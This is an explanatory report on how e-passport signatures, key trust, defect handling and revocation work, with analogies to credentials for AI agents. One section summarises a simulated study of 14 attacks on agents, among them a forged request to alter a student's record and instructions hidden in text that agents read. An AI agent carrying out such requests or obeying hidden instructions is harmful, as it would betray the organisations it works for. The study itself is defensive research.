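Singapore has checked e-passports at its border since 2006. *E-Passport Validation* (Rajeshkumar, 2018) reports that 34% of the documents arriving there in 2012 had some defect. States then began correcting their passports, and by 2018 the share had fallen to 16%. The chips were very reliable, and the defects were in how states had structured or written the data. Singapore found 23 different defects in passports from 55 countries. A defect does not always make the check fail, because some software accepts defects that other software rejects.

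One country's passports failed verification because it used two different hash algorithms when signing them. When a state signs a passport, it hashes the list of hashes, puts the result in a short record, then hashes that record and signs it. This country used SHA-512 for the list and SHA-256 for the record. Verification software assumed that both steps used the same algorithm, so it computed the wrong hash for the record and rejected the signature, although nobody had altered anything. The fault affected 78% of the e-passports that Singapore saw from that country.

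A fault in a document signer's certificate can affect many passports, because one signer may sign 100,000 of them. Of the 16,053 document signer certificates that Rajeshkumar counted in December 2021, 1,844 (about 11%) had errors. The faulty certificates came from 14 of the 45 countries in the count. Such mistakes still occur. *Updates to Doc 9303* (Rajeshkumar, 2025) lists 13 kinds of defect found in a one-month Finnish trial of digital travel credentials, including a country code in lower case.

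Some states cause a similar problem by leaving out data used in chip authentication. According to ICAO, the missing entry specifies which algorithms a reader should use, so the reader starts the test but cannot finish it, and the inspection may fail. In November 2025, ICAO's experts agreed to add a note to Document 9303 explaining that a reader can use a known set of algorithms instead. The workaround shouldn't help a forger, because a copied chip still lacks the secret key.

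### A new format for the photograph

States are also changing how they encode the photograph on the chip. ICAO calls this the most significant change for its members since e-passports began. Border authorities had to be able to read the new format by early 2026, and states must use it for all new passports from 2030. Biometric Update's *New ICAO biometric passport standard adds flexibility* reports a poll taken before the 2026 deadline at a meeting of Frontex, the EU border agency. Uwe Seidel, who chairs ICAO's working group on new technologies, asked 62 people there whether they knew of the new standard and its impact on border systems, and only 22% did.

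Passport suppliers and makers of inspection systems tried out the format together in Sydney and then in Singapore.

| | Sydney, October 2024 | Singapore, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants supplying sample passports | 13 | 10 |
| Inspection systems | 12 | 10 |
| Samples encoded correctly, among those encoded from scratch | 25% | 82% |
| Samples encoded correctly, among all samples | 52% | 86% |
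| Success in reading correct reference samples | 79% | 95% |
| Success in reading samples with deliberate errors | 37% | 62% |

ICAO gives the 25% and 82% as results for the samples in general, but Rajeshkumar's breakdown shows that they cover only the samples that suppliers encoded from scratch. Suppliers based the others on a ready-made reference file. Across all samples the improvement was smaller, though still large for four months' work. Neither source gives the total number of sample passports. The samples were made for testing, so these percentages are not failure rates at real borders, for which there appears to be no public EU figure.

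A genuine passport in the new format can pass passive authentication on an outdated reader, because the hash covers the photograph's data in whatever format the state chose. But if the reader's software cannot turn that data into a picture, neither an officer nor an automated gate can compare the photograph with the traveller.

The samples with deliberate errors exposed a gap in the rules. In Singapore, the organisers counted 62% of the attempts to read them as successes, but in most of these the reader displayed the photograph without warning that anything was wrong. Document 9303 specifies passports in detail but has no section on how an inspection system should behave. A separate test specification requires the system to fail if it finds an encoding error. In November 2025, 21 years after Belgium issued the first e-passport, ICAO's experts agreed to write the missing requirements, including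 how a reader should treat defective passports. Frontex will contribute, and the result may become Part 15 of Document 9303.

### Lists of known defects

In 2018, Rajeshkumar knew of three ways in which border authorities handled defects.

1. The system shows the failure to an officer, who decides. This was the most common method at automated gates.
2. The system keeps a list of known defects by country and accepts a passport if its failure matches an entry and its other checks succeed.
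3. Programmers change the software so that it can complete the check in spite of the defect.

For the passports with two hash algorithms, the third method is to use the algorithm the state named for each step. The signature must still match the data, so this doesn't help a forger. The second method accepts the passport despite the failed signature, so a forger who knows the list can take advantage by making a passport that fails in the expected way. According to Rajeshkumar, fraudsters have exploited such lists.

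Some lists are public. BSI offers Germany's, which it calls a deviation list, for download on its *Country Signing Certificate Authority* page, next to the country's master list and revocation list. ICAO's *Doc 9303 Machine Readable Travel Documents Part 3* has a section on the method. Programmers can use a published list to learn which faults their software must handle, but publishing it becomes a weakness when a system treats a match with the list as a substitute for a valid signature.

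Singapore changed its software and reduced the share of e-passports it could not verify from one in three to one in 5,000 by 2018. The computation took under 0.2 seconds, compared with 4 to 7.5 seconds for reading the chip. However, somebody has to analyse each new defect, and software cannot repair all of them. Some of the earliest US e-passports, from 2005, had a truncated Document Security Object, which left too little data to repair. Those passports have since expired.

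### False alarms and forgeries

Forgeries are so rare that even a low failure rate among genuine passports produces far more false alarms than arrests. When CBP, the US border agency, reported 12 arrests from its new system, it had checked about 3 million passports. CBP does not appear to have published how many genuine passports failed. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that 0.1% did:

3,000,000 × 0.001 = 3,000 false alarms

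3,000 ÷ 12 = 250 false alarms for each arrest

Only 12 of 3,012 alarms, or 0.4%, would then have led to an arrest. This share depends heavily on the failure rate.

| Share of genuine passports that fail | False alarms in 3 million checks | False alarms per arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02%, as in Singapore after the changes | 600 | 50 |
| 0.1%, hypothetical | 3,000 | 250 |
| 11%, the lowest figure border agencies gave Rajeshkumar | 330,000 | 27,500 |

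The agencies' highest figure was 46%. These numbers come from conversations, not published counts, and they vary with the travellers and the software. Rajeshkumar also heads a company that works on passport validation. But even if the true rate at a typical border were a tenth of the agencies' lowest figure, there would be 2,750 false alarms for each arrest.

Arrests undercount forgeries, which makes the ratio of false alarms to forgeries look worse than it is. An officer may turn someone away without an arrest, or may ignore a correct alarm. If the system had flagged 120 forgeries instead of 12, the hypothetical 3,000 false alarms would be 25 per forgery.

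An officer who checks 300 passports a day for 200 days a year handles 60,000. At the hypothetical rate, 60 genuine passports would fail each year, and the officer would see a passport that led to an arrest about once every four years. At a failure rate of 11%, the officer would have 33 false alarms a day.

Officers find nothing wrong after nearly every alarm, and the queue grows while they look. Waving through the next passport that sets off an alarm is therefore usually the right decision, but the check is worthless if officers always do so. Rajeshkumar warns that repeated errors desensitise officers to fraud. Officers also lose trust in the chip, and some come to believe that the cryptography is broken and anyone can falsify the data.

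An authority can also reduce false alarms by checking less, perhaps without knowing it. Protocolbench's *First results of eMRTD Interoperability Test 2016* (2016) reports that about half of the inspection systems at a test in London failed to detect a wrong country certificate that had been distributed beforehand. Seidel told the conference that this matched conditions at real borders. The result is ten years old and may not describe current readers. Still, Rajeshkumar points out that so many defective passports are in circulation that a border where no errors appear probably has a fault in its own system.

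### Who pays for refusing or falling back

When a check fails, the border authority can refuse the traveller or fall back on another check. A passport with a dead chip is still valid, and in its 2008 guidance ICAO calls it "perverse" to penalise a genuine traveller for the fault.

ICAO's advice depends on how the check failed. If the chip does not respond but a second reader and the booklet reveal nothing suspicious, the officer should admit the traveller as usual and suggest that they contact their passport office at home. If the signature does not compute correctly, the officer should also ask the issuing state whether it has a record of the passport before refusing entry, and may refuse if the record is missing or wrong.

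A refusal penalises the traveller, who could not have known that the state had encoded a field wrongly. A fallback instead takes up the border authority's staff time. If a second inspection took ten minutes, 3,000 false alarms would require 500 hours of work and 330,000 would require 55,000. ICAO's *Domestic Policy and Operational Procedures* therefore advises states to design their systems to avoid sending too many people to secondary inspection.

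A fallback also gives forgers another way in. Biometric Update's *When digital identity fails* argues that exploiting the procedure for unreadable chips may be easier than defeating the cryptography. The risk is greatest where the second inspection is hurried.

A state that issues defective passports suffers little whether borders accept or refuse them. Document 9303 does not have the legal force of ICAO's formal standards, and ICAO acknowledges that in practice acceptance at borders enforces compliance. If every border admits people with defective passports, the issuing state feels little pressure to correct the fault, but turning those people away would punish citizens for their state's mistake. ICAO has instead written to states to ask them to fix common defects. By 2018 it had sent nine letters, and seven states had replied that the fault was fixed, although the defective passports they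 had already issued remained in circulation.

### What a second inspection could be for an agent

Genuine signed web requests can also fail a check. If a website can't reach the directory that holds an operator's public key, the result is undetermined. If the website still has an old key after the operator has switched to a new one, it will find a genuine signature invalid. The same happens if an intermediary alters a part of the request that the signature covers. If signatures expire after a minute, an agent whose clock is two minutes slow will fail every time.

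Nobody appears to have published how often genuine agents fail such checks in everyday use. Developers test whether products built on related standards work together, and the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF proves real-world interoperability of HAIP 1.0* (2025) reports strong results from a week of tests on issuing and presenting digital credentials. But the passport record suggests that errors also show up after deployment. The genuine Claude agent that Chen and colleagues tested failed to get some pages. Some sites may not have recognised it, while others may refuse all agents, and the agent could not tell which was the case.

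Agents also face many more checks than travellers do. Suppose that a task takes 50 signed requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

or about one task in 20. A platform that sends a million requests a day would have 1,000 failures a day. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, that would take more than eight hours.

Otsuka and colleagues concluded that CIBA, a login standard that asks the user for consent through a separate channel such as a phone, cannot scale to the rate at which autonomous agents work. Their conclusion is convincing if a person has to approve every request or examine every failure, but less so if the shop asks the user only when a check fails on something important. If Anna's agent requests two refunds a month and 0.1% of the checks fail, she would have to step in about once every 40 years.

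After most failures the agent can try again, which takes almost no effort. If a key directory fails to respond once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are unrelated, two attempts in a row will both fail once in a million times. But a retry repeats the same test, so it won't get past a lasting fault. An officer's second inspection is more useful because the paper, the printing and the traveller's answers don't depend on the chip. Similarly, the shop can message Anna using contact details it already has, which doesn't depend on her agent's signature.

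The right fallback depends on what the agent requests. If it is only reading a product page, the shop can treat a failed signature like a missing one and show the page any unsigned visitor would get. A forger then gains nothing by adding a bad signature. If the agent asks for a refund to a new account, the shop can hold the money until Anna confirms. The delay is inconvenient for her, but losing the refund to a fraudster or having a genuine request refused outright would be worse.

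If the operator caused the fault, it can correct its software and sign the next request properly, whereas a passport with a badly encoded field keeps it for up to ten years. The fault may stop all of the operator's agents at once, but that makes it easier to notice. To correct the fault, the operator needs to know what went wrong. ICAO asks border authorities to report faulty chips to the state that issued them, and a website could similarly return an error that distinguishes a bad signature from a key it could not fetch.

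## Trust between countries without a common authority

To check a Belgian passport, a reader needs Belgium's country certificate, and the border authority needs some reason to believe that the certificate really is Belgium's. States have not set up a world authority to certify every country's key, although each reader would then have to store only one key. ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2021) requires each state to sign its own country certificate and does not allow the state to place it beneath a higher authority. Each border authority decides for itself which country certificates to accept.

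This rule applies even where national law requires a central controller above every certificate authority in the country. ICAO suggests that the controller countersign a copy for domestic use, while other states receive only the version the country signed itself.

A single world key would be convenient, but its holder could make a false certificate for any country, or cut a country off by refusing to certify it. Without a world key, a thief who steals Belgium's private key can forge only Belgian passports, as long as readers check that the country codes on the certificate and the passport match.

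States do share a register of names. ICAO assigns each issuer a three-letter code, and the border authority stores this code with the issuer's public key, so two issuers can't both claim to be BEL. However, the two-letter country code in a certificate can cover more than one issuer. Mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao issue passports separately but all use CN, so border authorities also have to check the name of the issuing organisation.

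### How a country's key first becomes trusted

Suppose Singapore's border authority receives an email with a certificate in Belgium's name. The certificate's own signature doesn't prove that Belgium issued it, since a fraudster could have made both. Singapore needs to confirm the certificate through a second channel that a fraudster is unlikely to control.

According to ICAO's *Frequently asked questions*, a certificate may arrive by email or from a website if the recipient also checks it another way, for instance against a printed hash sent by diplomatic mail. Singapore computes the hash of the emailed file and compares it with the printed one. A fraudster would have to tamper with both the email and the diplomatic mail. A diplomat can also deliver the certificate by hand. ICAO's standard also mentions a phone call, but this helps only if the official calls a number that didn't come from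 the email.

An authentic certificate may still belong to a state that guards its keys badly. ICAO therefore suggests that the receiving authority might examine the issuing state's policies and procedures before accepting the certificate.

Later keys take less work to verify. When Belgium replaces its key, it can use the old private key to sign a link certificate for the new public key. Singapore checks the link certificate with the old public key, which it already trusts, and can skip the phone call. But someone who had stolen the old private key could sign a link certificate for a key of their own. Singapore's trust in every later key therefore depends on the first exchange and on how well Belgium has guarded its keys since.

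A state that joins the Public Key Directory also has to send ICAO its country certificate through diplomatic channels and deposit it at a key import ceremony. ICAO completed 24 of these ceremonies in 2025, and at 13 of them a representative made the deposit in person in Montreal. ICAO then uses the key in that certificate to check what the state uploads, so someone who stole the state's directory login would also need the country's private key to add a false document signer.

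### From pairs to a directory

If 140 issuers exchanged certificates in pairs, each would have to deal with 139 others. Counting each pair once gives

140 × 139 ÷ 2 = 9,730 links.

With a central directory, 140 links are enough.

In a presentation, ICAO (2016) compared 56 bilateral exchanges among eight states, counting each direction separately, with 2 exchanges through the directory. This overstates the directory's advantage, because 56 is the total for all eight states, while 2 is one state's upload and download. All eight would need 16 exchanges through the directory. On the same basis, 140 issuers would need 19,460 exchanges without the directory and 280 with it, which is still a roughly seventyfold reduction.

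ICAO's governing council created the directory at the request of member states. A fifteen-member board, which includes China, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, is responsible for it. Only participants may upload, but anyone may download, including states that haven't joined. The directory saves states the work of collecting certificates, but they must still decide which ones to trust. ICAO's standard says that distributing a certificate does not establish trust in it.

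The directory publishes country certificates in master lists rather than one by one. A state can collect certificates from other states, check them, sign the collection and upload it, so that another state can get dozens of certificates from one source. ICAO also publishes its own list, which it signs with a key certified by the United Nations. That list contains 536 certificates, an average of between five and six per issuer, because old country keys stay on it alongside the current ones.

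A master list includes the certificates needed to check its own signature, so a forger could produce a complete and consistent list in France's name. The recipient must therefore already have France's country certificate from another source. One careful exchange with France to get that certificate can replace dozens of exchanges with the countries on its list, if the recipient is satisfied with how France checked their certificates. ICAO therefore describes master lists as a service for those who trust the issuing country.

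ICAO is not fully consistent about whether it trusts the certificates on its own master list. Its *Master List Policy and Procedure* (2020) says that ICAO does not assert that the certificates are trusted, only that it has performed due diligence. On its download page, ICAO writes that the certificates came through diplomatic channels and are "therefore trusted by ICAO". The two statements are compatible if ICAO's trust does not oblige anyone else to trust the certificates. But a border authority that loads each new edition without applying a policy of its own is, in effect, treating ICAO as a world authority.

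Master lists can also have gaps. States don't have to publish one, include any particular certificate or update their list when a country changes its key. ICAO issues new editions of its own list about every three months. ICAO's *Access to CSCA and DS Certificates* expects most states to combine bilateral exchange with downloads from the directory.

### Why compare several lists?

The more copies of a country certificate a state obtains from different sources, ICAO advises, the more confident it can be that the certificate is authentic. Suppose that any given master list has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a false Belgian certificate. If three compilers obtained their certificates independently, the chance that all three lists contain a false one is

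0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. It is lower still for all three to contain the same false one. But if two of the compilers simply copied the third, the chance is still 1 in 100, and three lists are worth no more than one. A border authority therefore needs to know how each compiler checked its certificates. ICAO recommends that the compiler's state describe this in its published policies.

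A false certificate might not contradict the genuine ones. Belgium may have five or six valid certificates at once, so a false seventh could go unnoticed. Comparing lists would show that only one contains it, but a genuine new certificate may also appear on only one list at first. An authority that waits until three lists agree is less likely to accept a false certificate, but until then it can't complete the check on Belgium's newest passports. Asking Belgium directly would shorten the wait.

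### Genuine passports that a state refuses

A valid signature can show that Russia issued a passport, but it doesn't oblige any other state to accept the passport. In December 2022 the EU decided not to accept Russian travel documents issued in occupied regions of Ukraine or breakaway territories of Georgia, or to people living there. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)662* (2022), the refusal applies to issuing visas and crossing the EU's external borders. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1061* (2023) lists the documents concerned.

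The European Commission wrote in its proposal for the law that Russia was issuing "ordinary Russian international passports" in areas such as Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, so these documents were not forgeries. If Russia signed the chips in the usual way, the passports would pass the signature check, but an EU officer would still have to refuse them.

The EU could not reject only some Russian passports by deleting Russia's country certificate from its readers. The certificate covers everything Russia signs, so the readers could no longer complete the check on any Russian passport, including those the EU still accepts.

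The opposite also happens, as with the Andorran passports that the United States accepted in 2022 without being able to check their signatures.

Storing another state's certificate commits a government to very little, which helps explain how hostile states can share a directory. ICAO's list of participants includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and the United States. The certificates are public, and a government has good reason to want an adversary's certificates because they help it detect passports forged in that country's name. Ukraine can use Russia's certificate to verify that Russia issued a passport without accepting that Russia had the right to issue it.

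### Whose keys should a shop accept?

A shop can likewise verify that a company called Acme signed an AI agent's credential and still decline to deal with Acme. To verify the signature, it first has to decide whether to accept Acme's key, or the key of whoever certified Acme. The published proposals and existing models differ in who makes that decision.

| Approach | Who decides which issuers to accept | Nearest passport equivalent |
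|---|---|---|
| Federation of organisations | Each member, or the members together | Bilateral exchange |
| Registry | The registry decides whom to list, and each verifier decides whom to believe | The Public Key Directory |
| Browser-style root programme | The company that makes the browser or runs the checking service | One master list that everybody uses by default |
| Decentralised identifiers | Each verifier | None, since anyone can create an identifier |

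In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose a registry called the NANDA index, which they describe as a quilt. Individuals could register their agents directly, companies could list each of their agents or only a link to their own agent store, and governments could have their own sections. The argument for a central index is the same as ICAO's, that it reduces the number of connections needed. Raskar and colleagues count 2N connections instead of N × N, so a thousand agents would need 2,000 instead of a million.

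Each index entry points to a longer, signed description of the agent. Companies, consortiums or certification authorities would sign the claims in these descriptions, working within "trust zones" whose authorities could certify one another's keys. Suppose a shop accepts the authority for banking agents, and that authority certifies the one for travel agents. The shop may then accept travel agents without having considered who vouches for them. This extends trust quickly, but it can also spread mistakes. ICAO rules out such cross-certification between countries, so Singapore can accept Belgium's certificate without accepting every country that Belgium accepts, and it relies on Belgium's master list only if it chooses to.

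Root programmes come from the web, where browser makers decide which certificate authorities their browsers accept. Most users never look at the list. Cloudflare similarly registers operators' keys, which spares small shops from deciding which agents to accept. On the web, however, an accepted authority can normally certify any website, so one careless authority endangers every site. A root programme for agents could avoid this by accepting each issuer only for its own agents, as border authorities accept each country only for its own passports.

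A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder can create without a central registrar, typically together with a key pair. An issuer can then sign statements about the holder, called verifiable credentials. In an August 2026 report for Australia's industry department, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues found that these standards were mature but that no widely trusted issuer existed to make agents' credentials meaningful. Without such a credential, an identifier shows a shop only that it is dealing with the same key as last time, and a fraudster can create thousands of identifiers. The report cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, in which researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90 agents per person.

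### A simulated federation of eight organisations

The proposal closest to the passport system is a federation with no root authority. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, November 2026) simulates one in which eight organisations each run their own certificate authority and exchange public keys in advance. An agent's certificate names its organisation and role. The recipient accepts the certificate only if a member signed it and that member is the organisation named. The second check is equivalent to comparing country codes on a passport.

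Each organisation resembles a university, with separate agents for admissions, financial aid, student records and advice, and a fifth that deals with outsiders. Nguyen and Husain tried 14 kinds of attack, most of them inside one organisation and some between two. They added the checks one layer at a time. At every stage, they planned 75 trials of each attack, three for each combination of five AI models and five wordings. Five models acting as judges voted on whether the attack had been stopped.

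| Checks in force | Share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| The agent's key | 49% |
| Also its certificate and issuer | 61% |
| Also its model, tools and standing instructions | 76% |
| Also limits on what it may do | 84% |

The 43% in the first row comes from the models themselves, which sometimes refused harmful requests. The certificate check raised the share of attacks stopped from 56% to 100% when the certificate came from outside the federation, and from 75% to 100% when one member vouched for another member's agent. When a partner organisation had been compromised, cutting it off raised the share from 37% to 93%.

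Keys and certificates account for 18 of the 41 percentage points gained. The other 23 came from checking the agent's software and limiting its actions. In one run, an agent asked another organisation to mark a student as graduated. The request passed the checks on identity, issuer and software, and only a rule that outsiders may read records but not change them stopped it. None of the layers targeted instructions hidden in the text an agent reads, and the share of those attacks stopped rose only from 51% to 52%.

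The checks barely affected ordinary tasks, which succeeded 91% of the time without them and 92% with them. Checking each request took about 174 microseconds, far less than a model takes to answer.

The overall figures need some caution. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain measured only the decisive stages and inferred the rest from how the checks operate. Across the other 11 attacks, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also among the models tested. The tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by November 2026, and newer ones may refuse more or fewer attacks unaided. All eight organisations ran inside a single program, so no signature was sent over a real network.

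The researchers created all eight organisations and made them members from the start, leaving out the vetting and admission of new members. This omission matters for the comparison with passports. The results support the claim that a federation without a root can enforce its rules once its members have accepted one another, but they do not show how organisations with no prior relationship would come to accept one another. The number of bilateral key exchanges would also grow quickly with membership, from 28 for eight organisations to 499,500 for a thousand. Nguyen and Husain leave the discovery of federation members to future work.

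### Few states, many companies

The comparison is weakest in assuming that issuers of agent credentials resemble states. ICAO has 193 member states. Most have existed for decades, and with some exceptions they recognise one another, which the directory could rely on. A state qualifies to join the directory by having ratified the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, so governments had settled who counted as a state long before they exchanged keys.

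A company that issues credentials to agents may be a month old and may not last the year. If there were 10,000 issuers, even a central directory would have to establish a first key for each. At ten key ceremonies every working day, this would take 1,000 working days, or about four years. By then, many issuers would have replaced their keys or closed.

Reputation also restrains states more than small companies. A government that knowingly signs false passports risks having other countries distrust all its citizens' passports, and it can't escape that distrust by changing its name. A company set up to commit one fraud doesn't need to be trusted afterward.

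Some agents have no obvious issuer. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to do so for agents that people run on their own machines. They consider Let's Encrypt, the free certificate service for websites, the closest analogue to the missing issuer because its use became nearly universal.

Let's Encrypt is a more useful analogy for cost than for trust. An equivalent for agents, like the service that Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024, could confirm that an unfamiliar operator controls a domain, but not that the operator is honest or will still exist next month. Shops would also have to accept the service's key. Browsers accepted the early certificates from Let's Encrypt because an established authority had certified its key.

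Accrediting issuers would leave each shop with fewer unfamiliar issuers to judge. An auditor would examine each issuer and publish a list of those that passed, and a shop could compare several auditors' lists as border authorities compare master lists. Card networks already do something similar. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. This can work between strangers because the banks and shops have already accepted Mastercard's rules. It also lets Mastercard decide who is admitted, a power that states never gave to a world authority.

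Company registration offers another starting point. Public registers last longer than most of the companies on them, and a registration number identifies a legal entity where a brand name may not. A shop, or a service acting for it, would have to trust perhaps a few hundred registers instead of many thousands of issuers. But a company can be registered and still behave badly, and a fraudster can form a new one cheaply in many countries. Registration also doesn't help a private person who runs an agent at home.

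For private people, a national digital identity could take its place. The state would confirm who the customer is, and the customer would vouch for the agent. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person to one root credential so that nobody can pose as several people, though they warn that such checks, which often rely on state-issued documents, are hard to scale. Passports could supply some of the evidence of identity. Since 2021, ICAO has run a pilot in which companies may use certificates from the directory in their own products, and 50 companies were taking part at the end of 2025. In principle, such a company could check Anna's passport chip and confirm her identity to a shop abroad. The shop's country might still not recognise the state that issued her passport, and people without a suitable document would be left out.

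These replies shift the question from the agent to the person or company behind it, for whom durable registers exist. They are convincing when the operator is a bank's customer or a registered business, but much less so when the operator wants to stay anonymous. They do not show how any agent will behave.

Somebody would also have to bring the accreditors, registers and governments together. In August 2026, six months after NIST began its work on agent identity, Reid and colleagues suggested that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organize a trusted identity system for agents on the open internet, but found that none had taken this on. Such a body would first have to decide who may join, a question that an existing treaty largely settled for the passport directory.

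## Withdrawing credentials, signing keys and algorithms

A body that admits issuers also needs a way to remove them, and an issuer needs a way to withdraw what it has signed. A signature still passes verification after the passport is stolen, the signing key is copied, or a flaw is found in the algorithm. Verifiers have to learn about these events from another source, and the information can take effect anywhere from half a second to ten years later.

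### One stolen passport

When Anna Berg reports her passport stolen, her government can only tell other countries not to accept it, because the thief has the chip and the government can't change it. INTERPOL keeps the international list, the Stolen and Lost Travel Documents database (SLTD), which it launched in June 2002. The list also covers documents that states have revoked or declared invalid, and stolen blank booklets.

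Only the country that issued a document can add it to INTERPOL's database of stolen and lost travel documents, according to INTERPOL's *SLTD database (travel and identity documents)*. That country's national INTERPOL office or another authorised police agency submits the record. Officers at airports and land borders search the database over INTERPOL's secure network. Some private companies can also have a customer's passport checked when the customer books a ticket, and INTERPOL passes any match to the police.

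The database held just over 10 million records from 93 countries in January 2006 (INTERPOL, 2006) and now holds about 138 million. INTERPOL's *Rapport annuel de 2024*, which has the latest full-year figures, reports 3.986 billion searches and 272,306 matches, or one match for about every 14,600 searches. INTERPOL's databases return an answer in half a second on average.

Some of those matches involve the passport's rightful holder. Travellers who find a passport they had reported lost can no longer use it, and INTERPOL warns that officers will seize it at the border. There appears to be no public figure for how many matches are of this kind.

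Checking the list and checking the signature detect different frauds. A thief with a blank e-passport can print a name in it and write data to the chip but can't sign the data, so a full signature check detects the fraud even if nobody has reported the blank stolen. Anna's passport has a valid signature, so the fraud can be detected only by checking the list.

The list works only if Anna notices the theft and reports it, her government passes the report on, and the border authority searches the database. In November 2025, ICAO's experts still had measuring how well states report to INTERPOL as one of their priorities. They were also still working out how to revoke a passport stored on a phone, including what should happen when a traveller loses or discards one device, since the same credential could be on several.

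### A leaked signing key

A state withdraws a signing key through a certificate revocation list, a signed file that identifies the certificates the state has revoked. ICAO requires a new list at least every 90 days, even if the state has revoked nothing. Without that rule, a border authority that had received no list for a year couldn't tell whether there had been no revocations or a list had failed to arrive.

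Part 12 of Document 9303 recommends that the state issue a new list within 48 hours after a compromise, rather than wait for the next due date. How soon the new list protects a border depends on how often the border authority downloads lists.

Suppose Belgium publishes a list on 1 March that is valid for 90 days, until 30 May. A thief copies a document signer's private key on 5 March. Belgium discovers the theft on 20 March and publishes a new list on 22 March.

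- A border authority that downloads lists every day stops accepting the key by 23 March.
- One that waits for the old list to expire accepts it until 30 May, 69 days after Belgium published the warning.
- Neither has any protection between 5 and 20 March, when only the thief knows.

Revoking the key also casts doubt on every genuine passport signed with it. Each signer is usually limited to 100,000 passports, so revocation could affect up to that many holders, some of them for nearly ten years.

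A border officer can't use issue dates to tell the genuine passports from the forgeries, because the thief can write any date into a forged passport, including one from before the theft. Only the issuing state can tell them apart, because it has records of the passports it issued. If each of the 100,000 holders crosses two borders a year and each inquiry to the state takes ten minutes, officers would spend about 33,000 hours on inquiries in the first year. The state could instead replace all the passports, at its own expense and with some trouble for the holders.

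Smaller batches would limit the damage. A state that issues two million passports a year could retire each signer after 10,000 passports instead of 100,000. A leak would then affect a tenth as many people, but the state would need at least 200 signers a year instead of 20, and would have to certify and protect each one.

A leak of the country's own private key would be much worse. Millions of passports depend on that key, and it also signs the revocation lists, so whoever stole it could sign a false list showing no revoked certificates. The state would have to warn other governments through a channel that doesn't rely on the key and then deliver its new certificate through diplomats, as it did the first time.

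There appears to be no published case of someone forging passports with a stolen state key. Hornek, the ICAO specialist who listed key compromise as a continuing problem in May 2026, gave no example. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because a state has reasons to keep such a theft quiet, and forgeries made with the right key would pass the check that might otherwise reveal them. The lack of published cases also means that nobody outside government has seen how border officials handle 100,000 doubtful passports.

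### Retiring a lock and a cipher

States are now replacing Basic Access Control (BAC), the older way of locking a chip so that only someone who has seen the inside of the booklet can read it, with a method called PACE. Identity Week explains that BAC is increasingly vulnerable to eavesdropping on the exchange between chip and reader. In November 2025, ICAO's experts agreed to retire 3DES, an old encryption method that BAC uses, on the same timetable as BAC.

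| Deadline | What states must do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Include PACE in the passports they issue |
| 1 January 2028 | Stop issuing passports with BAC or 3DES |
| 1 January 2038 | Have no such passports left in circulation |

The ten years between the last two deadlines match the life of a passport, since one issued on the last day of 2027 may be valid until the end of 2037. Until then, border authorities have to support both locks. ICAO can move faster when nobody depends on a method. At the same meeting, its experts agreed to drop the signature algorithm DSA immediately because no state was using it.

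Waiting ten years for passports that use BAC to expire is tolerable, because someone who defeats BAC can read a passport's data but can't forge a signature. The risk is mainly to the holder's privacy. If a signature algorithm were broken, however, a forger could make a new passport, backdate it and sign it with the old algorithm, and it would pass wherever readers still accepted that algorithm. Changing the signatures on new passports would not stop this. Readers would have to reject the old signatures, and they can't do that without also rejecting genuine passports that are valid for years to come.

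### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the RSA and elliptic-curve signature algorithms that passports use today. ICAO's experts noted that an attacker with one could derive private keys from the certificates and issue fraudulent passports. To steal a key, an attacker has to get into a particular state's systems, but this attack would need only the certificates, which are public, and would work against every state using those algorithms.

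Nobody knows when such a computer will exist. The experts agreed in November 2025 that states should be issuing passports with quantum-safe signatures by 2035, and some states plan to finish by 2030. They also discussed cutting the validity of passports to five years as an interim measure. The date of the switch and the validity period together determine how long passport readers must keep accepting the old signatures.

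| Year of the last passport with an old signature | Old signatures remain in use until, with ten-year passports | With five-year passports |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2040 | 2035 |
| 2035 | 2045 | 2040 |

Cutting validity from ten years to five therefore gains as much time as starting five years earlier. It also makes people renew twice as often, which in the long run doubles the number of passports a state must produce. Of 14 states that answered an ICAO questionnaire, 12 supported a binding limit of ten years, and nine favoured a recommendation of five. Another interim measure is to use longer keys.

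The experts disagreed about whether the new system should be hybrid, using traditional and quantum-safe signatures together, or pure, using only quantum-safe signatures. Hornek lists the possible arrangements as two separate key infrastructures, two linked by hybrid certificates, or only a new one.

The case for a hybrid is that the new algorithms have been tested for less time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was affected. If a passport has a signature of each kind and the reader requires both to be valid, a forger has to defeat both algorithms.

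That protection disappears if the reader accepts either signature, because the forger can then attack the weaker one. Yet border authorities will want to accept passports that have only the old signature for as long as those remain valid. The new algorithms already need larger keys and more computing power, and a hybrid also takes more space on the chip and gives states two systems to maintain. A pure system is simpler, but old readers can't check its signatures. ICAO's experts agreed to explore both and aim to have specifications and a timetable ready for their meeting in June 2027.

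The subject became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption and signature methods that internet security relies on, while testing models it has not released. The flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and neither company sees an immediate danger to the public. The companies told the US government, which called on 2 December for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography.

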